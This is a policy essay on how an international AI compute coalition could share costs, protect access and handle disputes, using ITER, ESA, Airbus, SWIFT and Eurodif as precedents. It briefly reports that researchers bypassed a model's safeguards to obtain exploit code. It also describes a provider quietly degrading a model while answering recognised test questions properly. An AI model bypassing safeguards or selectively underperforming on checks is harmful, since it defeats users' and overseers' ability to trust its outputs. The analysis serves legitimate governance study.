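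Each of the two revisions added about $5.2 billion to ITER's cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. The total is much harder to establish because nobody has a single set of accounts, although each government knows roughly what its own parts cost. An official estimate of €4.6 billion in 2016 covered only the central organisation, not the members' components, which Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* put at more than 80% of the price.

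ITER blamed its delays on the pandemic, manufacturing faults, optimistic planning and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before. A single country would have faced most of these problems too. But Pietro Barabaschi, the current director-general, writes in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) that organisational complexity and political constraints, including the international partnership, also contributed substantially to the overruns.

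Better management has helped ITER without any change in the members' shares. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects* reports that the project did only about 60% of its scheduled work before 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it did slightly more than scheduled (ITER, 2025). Part of this improvement comes from an easier schedule, but Barabaschi also reports that ITER did 30% more work in 2024 than in any previous year.

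The members did get some of the knowledge they paid for. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the superconducting wire needed for the project's strongest magnets. Nine suppliers in six member territories raised this to as much as 100 tonnes a year. Sharing out the work also gave governments a domestic reason to keep funding ITER through the delays. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports.

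### Paying by income and voting by state

CERN's members contribute mainly money, and CERN builds its accelerators itself. Each member's payment depends on its national income, but every member has one vote. In 2022 Germany, Britain and France paid about 48% of the members' contributions and had three of the 23 votes.

Each state sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists. They share the state's single vote, so the scientist cannot outvote the government's delegate. The arrangement still helps because people who understand the research hear the arguments directly and can tell their colleagues at home when a government is being unreasonable. Chatham House sees the mix of countries and disciplines as protection against capture by special interests.

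Most CERN decisions need a simple majority, although the council tries to get close to unanimity. The large contributors can accept majority voting partly because CERN publishes its results, so members can all use them without taking anything from each other, and there are no product profits to divide. A small majority that spent the money badly would also risk losing the members that provide most of it.

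CERN's members also fought over a site in the 1960s, when several countries wanted to host a much larger accelerator. They could not agree, and Britain withdrew from the plan in 1968. John Adams, who led the project, then proposed building the machine beside the existing laboratory, where it could use an older accelerator for the first stage of acceleration. This was cheaper, and no country would lose a new laboratory to a rival. The members approved the proposal in 1971, and Britain rejoined.

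### Paying only for some of it

In the early 1970s, the largest governments in Europe's space programme each wanted a different project. France wanted a rocket, West Germany a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain a satellite for communicating with ships. In 1973 they agreed to do all three, and each paid more than half the cost of the project it wanted.

ESA made this a permanent system when it began work in 1975. Every member must pay for the science programme and basic running costs, in proportion to national income. The members must agree unanimously on the overall level of this spending. Rockets, navigation, telecommunications, Earth observation and human spaceflight are optional. A state chooses how much to pay towards each and has no vote on those it has not joined. If a programme's costs rise more than 20% above the agreed amount, its participants can leave.

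ESA's optional programmes prevent many arguments, since a government that thinks astronauts are a waste of money need not pay for them. They also let ESA grow without all its members wanting the same things. At the Bremen meeting in November 2025, members pledged a record €22.1 billion over the following years. But an optional programme that every state would use may be underfunded if each hopes the others will pay.

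Governments are also willing to pay because ESA promises them fair return (*juste retour*), meaning contracts for their industry in proportion to their payments. It measures this with a ratio:

return = share of the value of contracts ÷ share of payments

The European Space Agency (ESA) calculates a state's return by dividing its companies' share of contracts by the state's share of funding. A state that pays 10% and whose companies get 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8. ESA gives technologically interesting work more weight, so it can't make up a state's share with only basic work such as pouring concrete. Its founding convention required special measures if a state's return fell below 0.8, and the members later raised that minimum.

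Fair return can raise costs because ESA may have to choose a more expensive supplier, split a job between countries, or pay a new company to learn something that another already does well. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed the system for fragmented supply chains and duplicated capacity, and recommended phasing it out. The European Court of Auditors found a related problem in the early development of Galileo, Europe's navigation system. Governments trying to help their own industries held up decisions, and the resulting compromises caused delays and extra costs.

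These costs are hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same space programme with open competition. The benefits are hard to measure for the same reason. In the 1980s, economists at the University of Strasbourg estimated that each unit of ESA spending brought its contractors about three units of economic benefits, such as new sales and lower costs. But they relied heavily on what the companies told them, and open competition might have produced similar benefits in different countries.

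Fair return is worthwhile if it attracts more money than it wastes. If it raises costs by 10% but persuades governments to contribute 25% more, ESA can do about 14% more work (1.25/1.10). If governments would have contributed nearly as much anyway, ESA can do less. Small states would probably have paid less under open competition, since large companies in France, Germany and Italy would have won much of the work. CERN has a cheaper way to help such states. When a company from a state with too few contracts bids close to the lowest price, CERN can let it match that price and win the contract.

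### One aircraft and two bosses

Airbus divided work between countries but also had to sell its aircraft to airlines that could buy from Boeing. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British partners joined later. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the countries specialised: France in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails. Tan and colleagues think this made the company more efficient. Each country made the same kind of part for hundreds of aircraft and got better at it, whereas ITER's suppliers made a few enormous parts once.

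The original partners owned Airbus and also sold it parts, and they kept their true costs to themselves, so Airbus managers could not tell what an aircraft cost to build. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS, and the following year Airbus became a single company, owned by EADS and Britain's BAE Systems. EADS still had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role.

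The weakness of this arrangement showed in the A380, a double-decker aircraft with about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg used an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and changes did not carry over properly. When fuselage sections reached Toulouse for final assembly, some cables were too short. Workers had to rewire the first aircraft by hand, and deliveries fell about two years behind. In 2006 EADS expected the delays to cut its profits by €4.8 billion over several years.

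A company from one country can also use incompatible software, but these factories had belonged to separate national companies and kept their own methods. A divided leadership could not easily make either side change. In July 2007 EADS moved to a single German chairman and a single French chief executive.

The governments gave up more influence after 2012, when German opposition ended a planned merger with BAE Systems. Under a new agreement, France and Germany could each hold up to 12% of EADS and Spain about 4%. The states lost their special powers over strategy and the choice of managers but kept some safeguards for sensitive defence work. The factories and their jobs mostly stayed where they were even without those powers, with Britain still making wings and Germany still making fuselages.

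### Trying the same bargains on a data centre

A shared AI data centre would suit side payments to the states that don't host it, because one large site is usually cheaper than several small ones. Suppose five states could build one site for €10 billion or five national sites with the same total compute for €11 billion. They could pay each of the four other states up to €250 million from the savings without spending more than five sites would cost. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so the host's economic gain might not be much larger than €250 million. The host would also gain physical control of the machines, which is harder to price. The other states might prefer extra machine time to money, or a smaller site of their own that could keep essential services going.

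Founders would have much less time to bargain than ITER's did. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues found, the compute behind leading models grows more than eightfold in 18 months. A coalition that argued about a site for that long could approve a cluster that was already far too small. It would do better to agree on the compensation first, set a date for choosing the host, and let independent experts choose if the members miss that date.

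Promising the next site to a state that loses the bid to host is more believable when hardware is short-lived. Europe promised more than 20 years ago to support Japan as host of the next reactor, and no such reactor exists yet. An AI coalition would have to buy new chips within about five years, so the losing state could realistically expect to host the next cluster. Moving everything each time would waste the buildings and power lines, which last much longer than chips. The coalition could instead keep the old site for running models and train new ones at the next.

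ITER's in-kind contributions would be a poor model for buying chips. If each member bought its own, the cluster might contain several incompatible types, and in a large training run the fastest chips often have to wait for the slowest. A single buyer could also negotiate a better price. Chatham House points out that AI hardware is modular, so a coalition could expand much faster than earlier scientific projects did. It would lose some of that advantage if every expansion required new deals over which country supplies which parts. Members could still contribute land, electricity or staff in kind, since these don't have to match.

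Fair return would also bring members less work than it seems to offer, because money spent on chips from outside the coalition would not come back as contracts. If those chips took 60% of the budget, a member that paid €1 billion could expect only about €400 million in contracts for its industry. ESA's ratio would not show this shortfall, because it compares members only with one another, and every member could still have a perfect score of 1. Buying worse chips from members' own firms to keep more of the money at home would defeat the purpose of the project.

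The coalition would do better to guarantee each member machine time. It can divide the time by the hour without redesigning anything, and members can use their hours to help their own companies and researchers. But a frontier training run may need the whole cluster for months, and members would then have to accept access to the finished model in place of some of their hours.

Optional participation could settle disputes over which models to train. Members might all pay for the site, security and testing, then choose whether to join a project on drug design or customer service. When some members opt out, the project becomes more expensive for the rest. If ten states share a fixed cost equally and four leave, each of the remaining six pays two thirds more. ESA's rule that only participants vote would need an exception to let all members vote on safety, because a dangerous model could harm members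 that had refused to pay for it.

The case for a single manager is stronger than the case for guaranteeing each state a share of the work. Airbus and ITER both had trouble when the people responsible for the whole project could not control those making the parts. Both did better after changing their management, though other things changed too. A data centre would need a manager who could choose one type of chip, cancel a late contract and move staff without asking each government. Governments would still decide how much to spend and whether to release a model. They should probably compensate the states that are not chosen as the site with money or computing time, and not offer the director's job as part of the deal.

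## Who can cut off access, whatever the votes say?

A promise of machine time compensates a state only if the machines keep running and the state can reach them. The host state, the chip supplier, the company that runs the site, the power company and a hostile army can each stop the machines or block access without winning a vote. In the clearest recent case, a dispute between a government and a company in the same country cut off users worldwide.

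### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's own foreign employees.

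The Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Its older models kept working. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

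The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, though it reports that the Commerce Department's own testers also thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

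Allied governments lost access even though they had no part in this dispute. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been given Mythos 5 to protect services such as energy, water and health. Washington refused the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, an exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this work did not secure Britain's access to the model.

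The G7 leaders met at Évian in France a few days later and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the most advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing the models was in both sides' interest, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). President Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports. The summit ended without an agreement. Clubic points out that Washington would define who counted as a trusted partner and could withdraw that status on its own.

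On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised government testers expanded early access to future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved. The government had requested this without issuing a public order.

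Allied pressure doesn't seem to have ended the shutdown. Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the reversal to Anthropic calming White House worries about the safeguards. Leicht argues that the administration was responding to a domestic security concern, not targeting allies. In his account, it chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and it did not seriously consider the effects abroad. If he is right, a coalition could not have prevented the order by threatening to retaliate, because the administration was giving little thought to how other countries would respond.

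A coalition running its own copy of a model on machines outside the United States would have been much less exposed to the order than Anthropic's customers were. If those machines were in Virginia, a similar order could bar most of the coalition's staff, as foreign nationals, from using its own model. Lawyers still disagree about whether export controls can regulate access to a model, but Anthropic complied within hours, and a court case would have taken far longer than 19 days.

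Export controls on chips work more slowly, because chips that have already been delivered keep working. A coalition that depends on American chips, as EuroHPC does, would keep its present machines but fall behind over the next few years. It would have time to look for another supplier, though there might not be one.

### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks send each other to arrange payments, and a bank without it can hardly do business abroad. It is a closer parallel to a coalition than Anthropic is, because the banks that use SWIFT also own it, while Anthropic's customers had no formal control.

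In March 2012 the EU banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them two days later. American senators had been preparing penalties for SWIFT if it did not act, but the legal order came from the EU, whose law SWIFT has to obey. Most of the banks returned in early 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers.

The second disconnection went against the host's wishes. President Trump withdrew the US from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. The EU stayed in and passed a rule forbidding European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several of them, including the central bank, saying it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system.

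The United States had leverage over SWIFT's other owners because they needed access to dollars far more than they needed Iranian business, even though it did not host SWIFT and could not outvote them. France, Germany and Britain set up a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. An AI coalition could face the same pressure through its operating company. If the company earned most of its income in the United States, an American threat to that income might influence it more than instructions from the coalition's board.

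### Landlords, operators and electricity

A host state usually has milder tools than a police raid. The French nuclear regulator halted ITER's assembly in 2022 using its ordinary safety powers. A host could similarly refuse a data centre a building permit, deny visas to foreign engineers or open a tax investigation, and it might have a legitimate reason for each.

Some hosts go further and give themselves power over a company's decisions. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to do this with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch order covered the head office, which still depended on those factories. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

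A coalition can ask its host to give up some of these powers by treaty. Switzerland's agreement with CERN, for example, bars Swiss officials from entering the laboratory without CERN's permission. Such a promise makes a raid more embarrassing and gives the other members grounds for a legal complaint, but they still couldn't physically stop the host's police from entering.

The operating company has physical control too, and may use it for its own reasons. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives as its main example a 2022 attack by Ukrainian sea drones on Russian ships off Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. Nearly four years later, the American company Planet Labs agreed to withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.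 Neither Ukraine nor Planet Labs' foreign customers had standing to overrule these decisions.

Gupta worries most about a "soft kill switch", where a provider slows a service down or quietly supplies a worse model, which customers might mistake for an ordinary fault. Customers can catch crude versions by running their own tests every day. If a model's score on 1,000 test questions falls from its usual 80% to 75%, the drop is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A provider that recognised the test questions could answer those properly and degrade the rest, so the coalition would need to keep changing them. It would be safer for the coalition to run the model on its own machines.

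Cutting the electricity is cruder but very effective. Data centres typically have batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a few days, and a site that draws as much power as a city cannot easily find another supplier. A site with its own gas turbines still needs a pipeline. A power cut does not destroy the weights, though, and a training run can restart from its last saved point. The host can therefore cut the power temporarily, which makes a power cut easier to threaten.

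### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, citing the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Payment firms, a delivery service and several large Emirati banks reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it served the American military, and Amazon did not comment on that claim.

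Fire and power cuts added to the damage. Sprinklers soaked some of the equipment, and one operator had to wait for permission to restore the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Drones disrupted the Bahrain sites again later in March, as The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports.

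Amazon divides each region into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. This defeated the usual backup arrangements (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Engineers had planned for accidents, which rarely hit two sites on the same night, but an attacker can choose to hit both.

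Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Amazon had also given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach.

A coalition could protect its model weights in the same way, by keeping copies in several countries, but it could not back up its chips. It would also have to consider how its members used the shared computers. If one member used a shared site to plan air strikes, its enemies might attack the site, and the other members would lose their compute because of a war they had not joined.

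### Spreading the machines

The simplest protection against any one host is to build in several countries. If a coalition divides its compute equally among four hosts, a hostile host or a drone attack on one site can take away at most a quarter of it. The remaining sites can keep serving users, perhaps more slowly. Each host also has a reason not to seize its own site, because the others can cut it off from theirs.

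Spreading machines across distant sites slows training more than it slows running finished models. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, which takes longer over long distances, although newer methods need less traffic between sites. A coalition might therefore keep its largest training cluster in one place and spread out only the machines that run finished models. The country hosting the cluster would then have little power to cut off the models that other members' hospitals and ministries already use, but it could still stop the coalition from training the next one.

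Placing data centres in different countries does not remove their dependence on a shared supplier. Sites in four countries may all run the same American chips and software, and one export order could affect them all. Each additional site that holds a usable copy of the model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them.

### A key in nine pieces

Encryption can deal with part of the theft problem. The coalition scrambles the weights with a secret number, the key, and can then store the scrambled copies anywhere, because they are useless without it. The coalition must still decide who holds the key, since a single state holding it would control the model, and giving it to each of nine states would let any of them use the model alone.

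The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way round this in 1979, which divides a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three states should be able to unlock the model. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and writes down the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The first state receives *f*(1) = 10, the second *f*(2) = 13 and the third *f*(3) = 16. Any two states can draw the line through their two points and see that it crosses zero at 7. A state with only one point can draw a line through it to any number at all, so it learns nothing useful. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point gives no information whatever.)

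For a larger group, the coalition uses a curve with more terms. With nine states and a threshold of six, it is

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

where *s* is the key and the other five numbers are random. Six points determine the curve, and five do not. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes this threshold for nine founding members, alongside shared off switches, to guard against an American takeover of the project.

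Recovering the key takes shares from six of the nine states, so any four can block use by refusing to provide theirs. The project can continue if three shares are lost, but each loss reduces by one the number of states needed to block use.

| Keys lost | Keys left | Refusals needed to block use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | None, because nobody can unlock the model |

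After three losses, every remaining state has a veto that the treaty did not grant. The coalition should therefore issue a new set of keys after the first loss, while it still has more members than it needs.

Dividing the key also makes a leak much less likely. Nine full copies of the weights, each with a 5% chance of leaking, give a 37% chance of at least one leak. If a leak requires six of the nine keys, each with the same 5% chance, the risk falls to about one in a million. That figure assumes the keys leak independently, and it would be far too low if one spy agency had broken into several governments. Dividing the key also makes outside pressure harder to apply. Leicht expects the United States to tempt individual members away from a rival project with data centre investment and exemptions from export controls, but it would have to win over four of the nine to block use of the model.

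The system is weakest when the states use the key. To run at a useful speed, a model has to be unscrambled on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy it. Some chips have protected areas meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from such areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. Their attack required physical access to the machine, which the host has.

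### Rules inside the chips

A more ambitious answer is to build the coalition's rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore this idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, in a case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This processor would monitor the chip and block anything the rules prohibited, such as a very large training run that had not passed safety tests. The rules could change only if the required states signed an update with their cryptographic keys.

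Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of deciding who must sign an update. In the first, a few major states or blocs must all agree. In the second, the update needs *k* of *n* votes, and members can have different numbers of votes.

They concentrate on approvers because they doubt that a major state would accept being outvoted. A majority could write rules that slowed down the type of chip one state relied on, or that forced a leading state to share its technology. A major state would therefore demand enough votes to block new rules alone, which would in effect make it an approver. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed at *n* − *k* votes, but this is one too few. If a rule needs six votes out of nine to pass, blocking it takes four votes, not three.

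The drawback of having approvers is that the state least worried about a danger decides whether the chips guard against it. Adding approvers makes this worse, since a larger group is more likely to include a government that worries very little. Supermajority voting avoids the problem and can restrain a state that is becoming too powerful. States might accept it if none of them knew which would be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock imagined this same uncertainty, but it hardly exists in today's AI industry, where everyone knows which state is ahead.

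The rules also need an expiry date, or a state could avoid an inconvenient update by never installing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest about three months, after which a chip locks unless it has new rules. But then any approver could threaten to lock every chip in the system by refusing to sign new rules. An approver that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips would gain even more by refusing, because only its rivals' chips would stop working.

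Their main remedy is to let a majority of approvers extend the old rules. With three approvers, two could still refuse and make demands of the third. But if a single approver could extend the rules, it could publicly sign a stricter update while secretly keeping its own data centres on the old rules. To catch this, chips could report which version they were running, but a government might claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit.

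All of this depends on trusting the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, made by rival blocs, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in every 1,000 would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise that to 95%. But a state that wanted to steal a model rather than train one might need only one compromised device, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

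### When the switch is the threat

Off switches are meant to stop a host from taking over a project. An ordinary remote switch is a poor defence, since a host that has seized the site can unplug the network cable before the signal arrives. A licence that expires works better, because the chips stop unless the other members renew their permission, say every week. A host that cuts the cable also blocks the next renewal, so the chips stop when the current licence runs out.

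Both kinds of switch, and divided keys, let the members deny the machines to others, including fellow members. They cannot force anyone to provide machines or make a host keep the power on. If the host seized a site and the other members let the site's licence expire, nobody could use it. That prospect might discourage a seizure, but if one happened anyway, the members would still need machines elsewhere.

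A member could also use its switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute. As with false alarms, requiring three states to act together makes this much rarer, but only if each state decides independently. Three states with a common grievance would not decide independently, and a trade dispute could easily give them such a grievance.

Aarne and Petrie describe a licence with the opposite default. Chips would accept a licence from any one of several major states, so a user would lose access only if all of them refused to issue one. This would protect users well against blackmail but would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover, because a host that was one of the licensing states could license itself. Such a licence would suit the chips that serve hospitals and power grids, while the training cluster could remain under a rule that lets three or four members together stop it.

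Some people may want the switch to give weaker states leverage. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto, where each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute. They would not expect anyone to use it regularly. It would be meant to let states that had fallen behind press the leaders to slow down or share. This could work between blocs of similar strength. But if a small state switched off an American cluster, the United States could respond with sanctions or force, and the switch would offer no protection against either.

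### A state that does not need the key

A divided key does not restrain a state that already has an unscrambled copy of the model. The state might have kept a copy from an early stage of training, or made one while the model was running on its territory. The key also does not restrain a state with enough chips and engineers to train a similar model. In both cases, the state most able to ignore the coalition is probably the one the key was supposed to control.

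One reply is that a stolen copy of a model soon goes out of date. A member that took this year's model would lose access to next year's and its share of the compute. This is persuasive if members gain from many successive models, but much less so if one model is powerful enough to give its owner a lasting lead. Another reply is that a state cannot quickly leave a system of restricted chips, because it would first have to manufacture unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would give the other states time to react, but acknowledge that somebody would also have to track the large stock of ordinary chips that already exists.

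They also argue that a state able to break such an agreement might still choose to keep it. In their model of two rival blocs, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Losing a race for AI dominance is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. If winning is worth *W*, the chance of catastrophe in a race is *d*, and the bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p* when there is no catastrophe, it has no reason to break it as long as

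*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie choose *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1. With these values, a bloc would need a better than 74% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile. They think inspectors could detect cheating early enough to keep the bloc's chance of winning below that.

The result depends heavily on *W*. Aarne and Petrie note that it would lie somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued each additional unit of territory and resources equally. The chance of winning that a state needs before a race is worth starting falls to 56% when *W* is 2 and 22% when it is 5. Once *W* exceeds about 2.2, even a race with equal odds is worth starting. A government would keep the agreement if it saw AI dominance as a modest improvement on the present balance of power, but it might not if it thought dominance would determine the course of the next century, however well the other members had divided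 the keys.

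## What happens when members fall out, leave or are shut out?

A government that thinks its partners have broken the rules usually has several remedies to try before it leaves. Most treaties put the easy, reversible ones first. The governments negotiate, and if that fails, a mediator proposes a settlement that neither side has to accept. The dispute then goes to arbitration or a court, whose decision binds both sides. Suspending a member's rights is usually a later step, and withdrawal or expulsion is the last.

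ITER's agreement has the first two steps but only part of the third. If talks fail, either side can ask the chair of the ITER council to mediate, at a meeting that must start within 30 days and finish within another 60. The mediator then recommends a solution. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree, so a member that expects to lose can refuse. A coalition that wants binding decisions has to get every member's consent to arbitration in the founding treaty, before members know which side of a dispute they will be on.

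### Breach and exit in the law of treaties

If a treaty has no rules on breach and exit, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides the default rules. These also apply to treaties that create international organisations, subject to each organisation's own rules. The United States and France never joined the convention, but governments and courts treat most of these rules as binding custom.

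A breach matters most if it is "material", meaning that a state has repudiated the treaty without a legal ground or violated a provision essential to its purpose. Refusing to pay at all or selling the coalition's model weights would probably qualify, but paying a month late would hardly do so.

If one of nine members commits a material breach, the other eight can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everybody. A member especially harmed by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. Any innocent member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, where one state's rearmament endangers all the others. A member that published the weights of a dangerous model would endanger the others in a similar way.

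The other eight members must all agree to a collective suspension, so one loyal ally can block it. The founders can avoid this by writing their own rule on breach into the treaty, which takes priority over the convention's. They might let six of the other eight suspend a member, or make the penalty automatic, as in EuroHPC, where a member that has not paid loses its votes. They would also want a faster procedure, because the convention normally requires a state to give three months' notice before it suspends or leaves a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the states have to go back to negotiating.

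If a treaty has no exit clause, a member can withdraw only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, it must give a year's notice. A state can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed the obligations it still has to perform. Governments already expect rapid progress in AI, so a member would struggle to argue in 2030 that such progress was unforeseen.

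Hungary tried this argument over a pair of dams on the Danube, which it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia in 1977. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version, diverting most of the river in 1992. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work, nor Czechoslovakia to divert the river. It also held that neither the end of communism nor new environmental knowledge had ended the treaty. The court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's part in the project, to negotiate, and they were still negotiating two decades later.

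That is one reason governments often prefer a bargain to a judgment. A court decides who broke which obligation, but it can't run a dam or make two governments work together. A bargain can also cover matters outside the treaty, and it spares both sides the risk of losing outright. It is sometimes quicker, too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Iran Settle Financial Disputes*, Iran agreed to pay $105 million to settle some 2,750 small American claims from its revolution at once, or about $38,000 each. A tribunal would have needed many years to hear them one by one.

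### Iran's share of a French plant

Eurodif was founded in 1973 to enrich natural uranium for use as power station fuel. State bodies from France, Italy, Spain and Belgium owned it, and each could take output in proportion to its share of the capital. Iran joined under agreements of 1974 and 1975. It lent $1 billion to France's Atomic Energy Commission and received 40% of a French-controlled company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. This stake entitled Iran to 10% of the uranium. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

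Iran was the first to break its contract with Eurodif. After the 1979 revolution, the country's new rulers gave up nuclear power, and that June they told Eurodif that they would not take the uranium or pay for it. The first delivery would have been due in January 1981, according to *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, a report to the French Senate (Genton, 1980). Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, and Iranian governments have since used the case to argue that they must enrich uranium themselves.

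Iran wanted its loan back with interest. France accepted that it owed the money, but Eurodif claimed more than 9 billion francs for the sales it expected to lose by 1990. Eurodif began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, and in October 1979 a French court granted its request to freeze the loan repayments in the meantime.

The two sides then spent almost ten years arguing about the freeze. An appeal court lifted it in 1982 because other countries' courts cannot normally seize a state's public money. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, disagreed in 1984, reasoning that this protection can end where a state has put the money into a commercial project. It upheld the freeze in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (March 1989). None of these rulings decided how much either side owed the other.

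In October 1986 France and Iran agreed on a partial repayment, with a planned first instalment of $330 million. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) reports that pro-Iranian militants in Lebanon were then holding eight French hostages and had listed repayment among their demands. Both governments denied any connection between the agreement and the hostages. By September 1989 France had repaid $630 million, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989), while its courts were still upholding the freeze.

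A related dispute, over power stations that France was to build in Iran, did produce awards against both sides. In February 1991 arbitrators ordered the French builder Framatome to pay Iran 550 million francs (MEES's *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991)). That October other arbitrators ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two partners 4.06 billion francs.

In July 1991, when the foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement, Iran asked for some of the uranium after all and France refused, according to French newspapers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France said the delivery contract had expired in 1990.

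Iran and France settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion in total, but American prices had risen about two and a half times since 1975, so this was worth less than the original loan. The French companies received compensation, partly from an export insurer. Iran kept its indirect 10% of Eurodif without any right to the uranium or the technology, as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed. In 2007, France froze Iran's dividends under UN sanctions.

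Italy also found that it had bought too much of Eurodif, because its nuclear programme was running late. It negotiated a cut in its share from 25% to 16.25% and stayed. Politics probably explains much of the difference, since Italy was an ally and had not had a revolution. But Italy also asked for new terms instead of first refusing to meet the old ones. An AI coalition could make such changes easier by letting members sell part of their share to one another.

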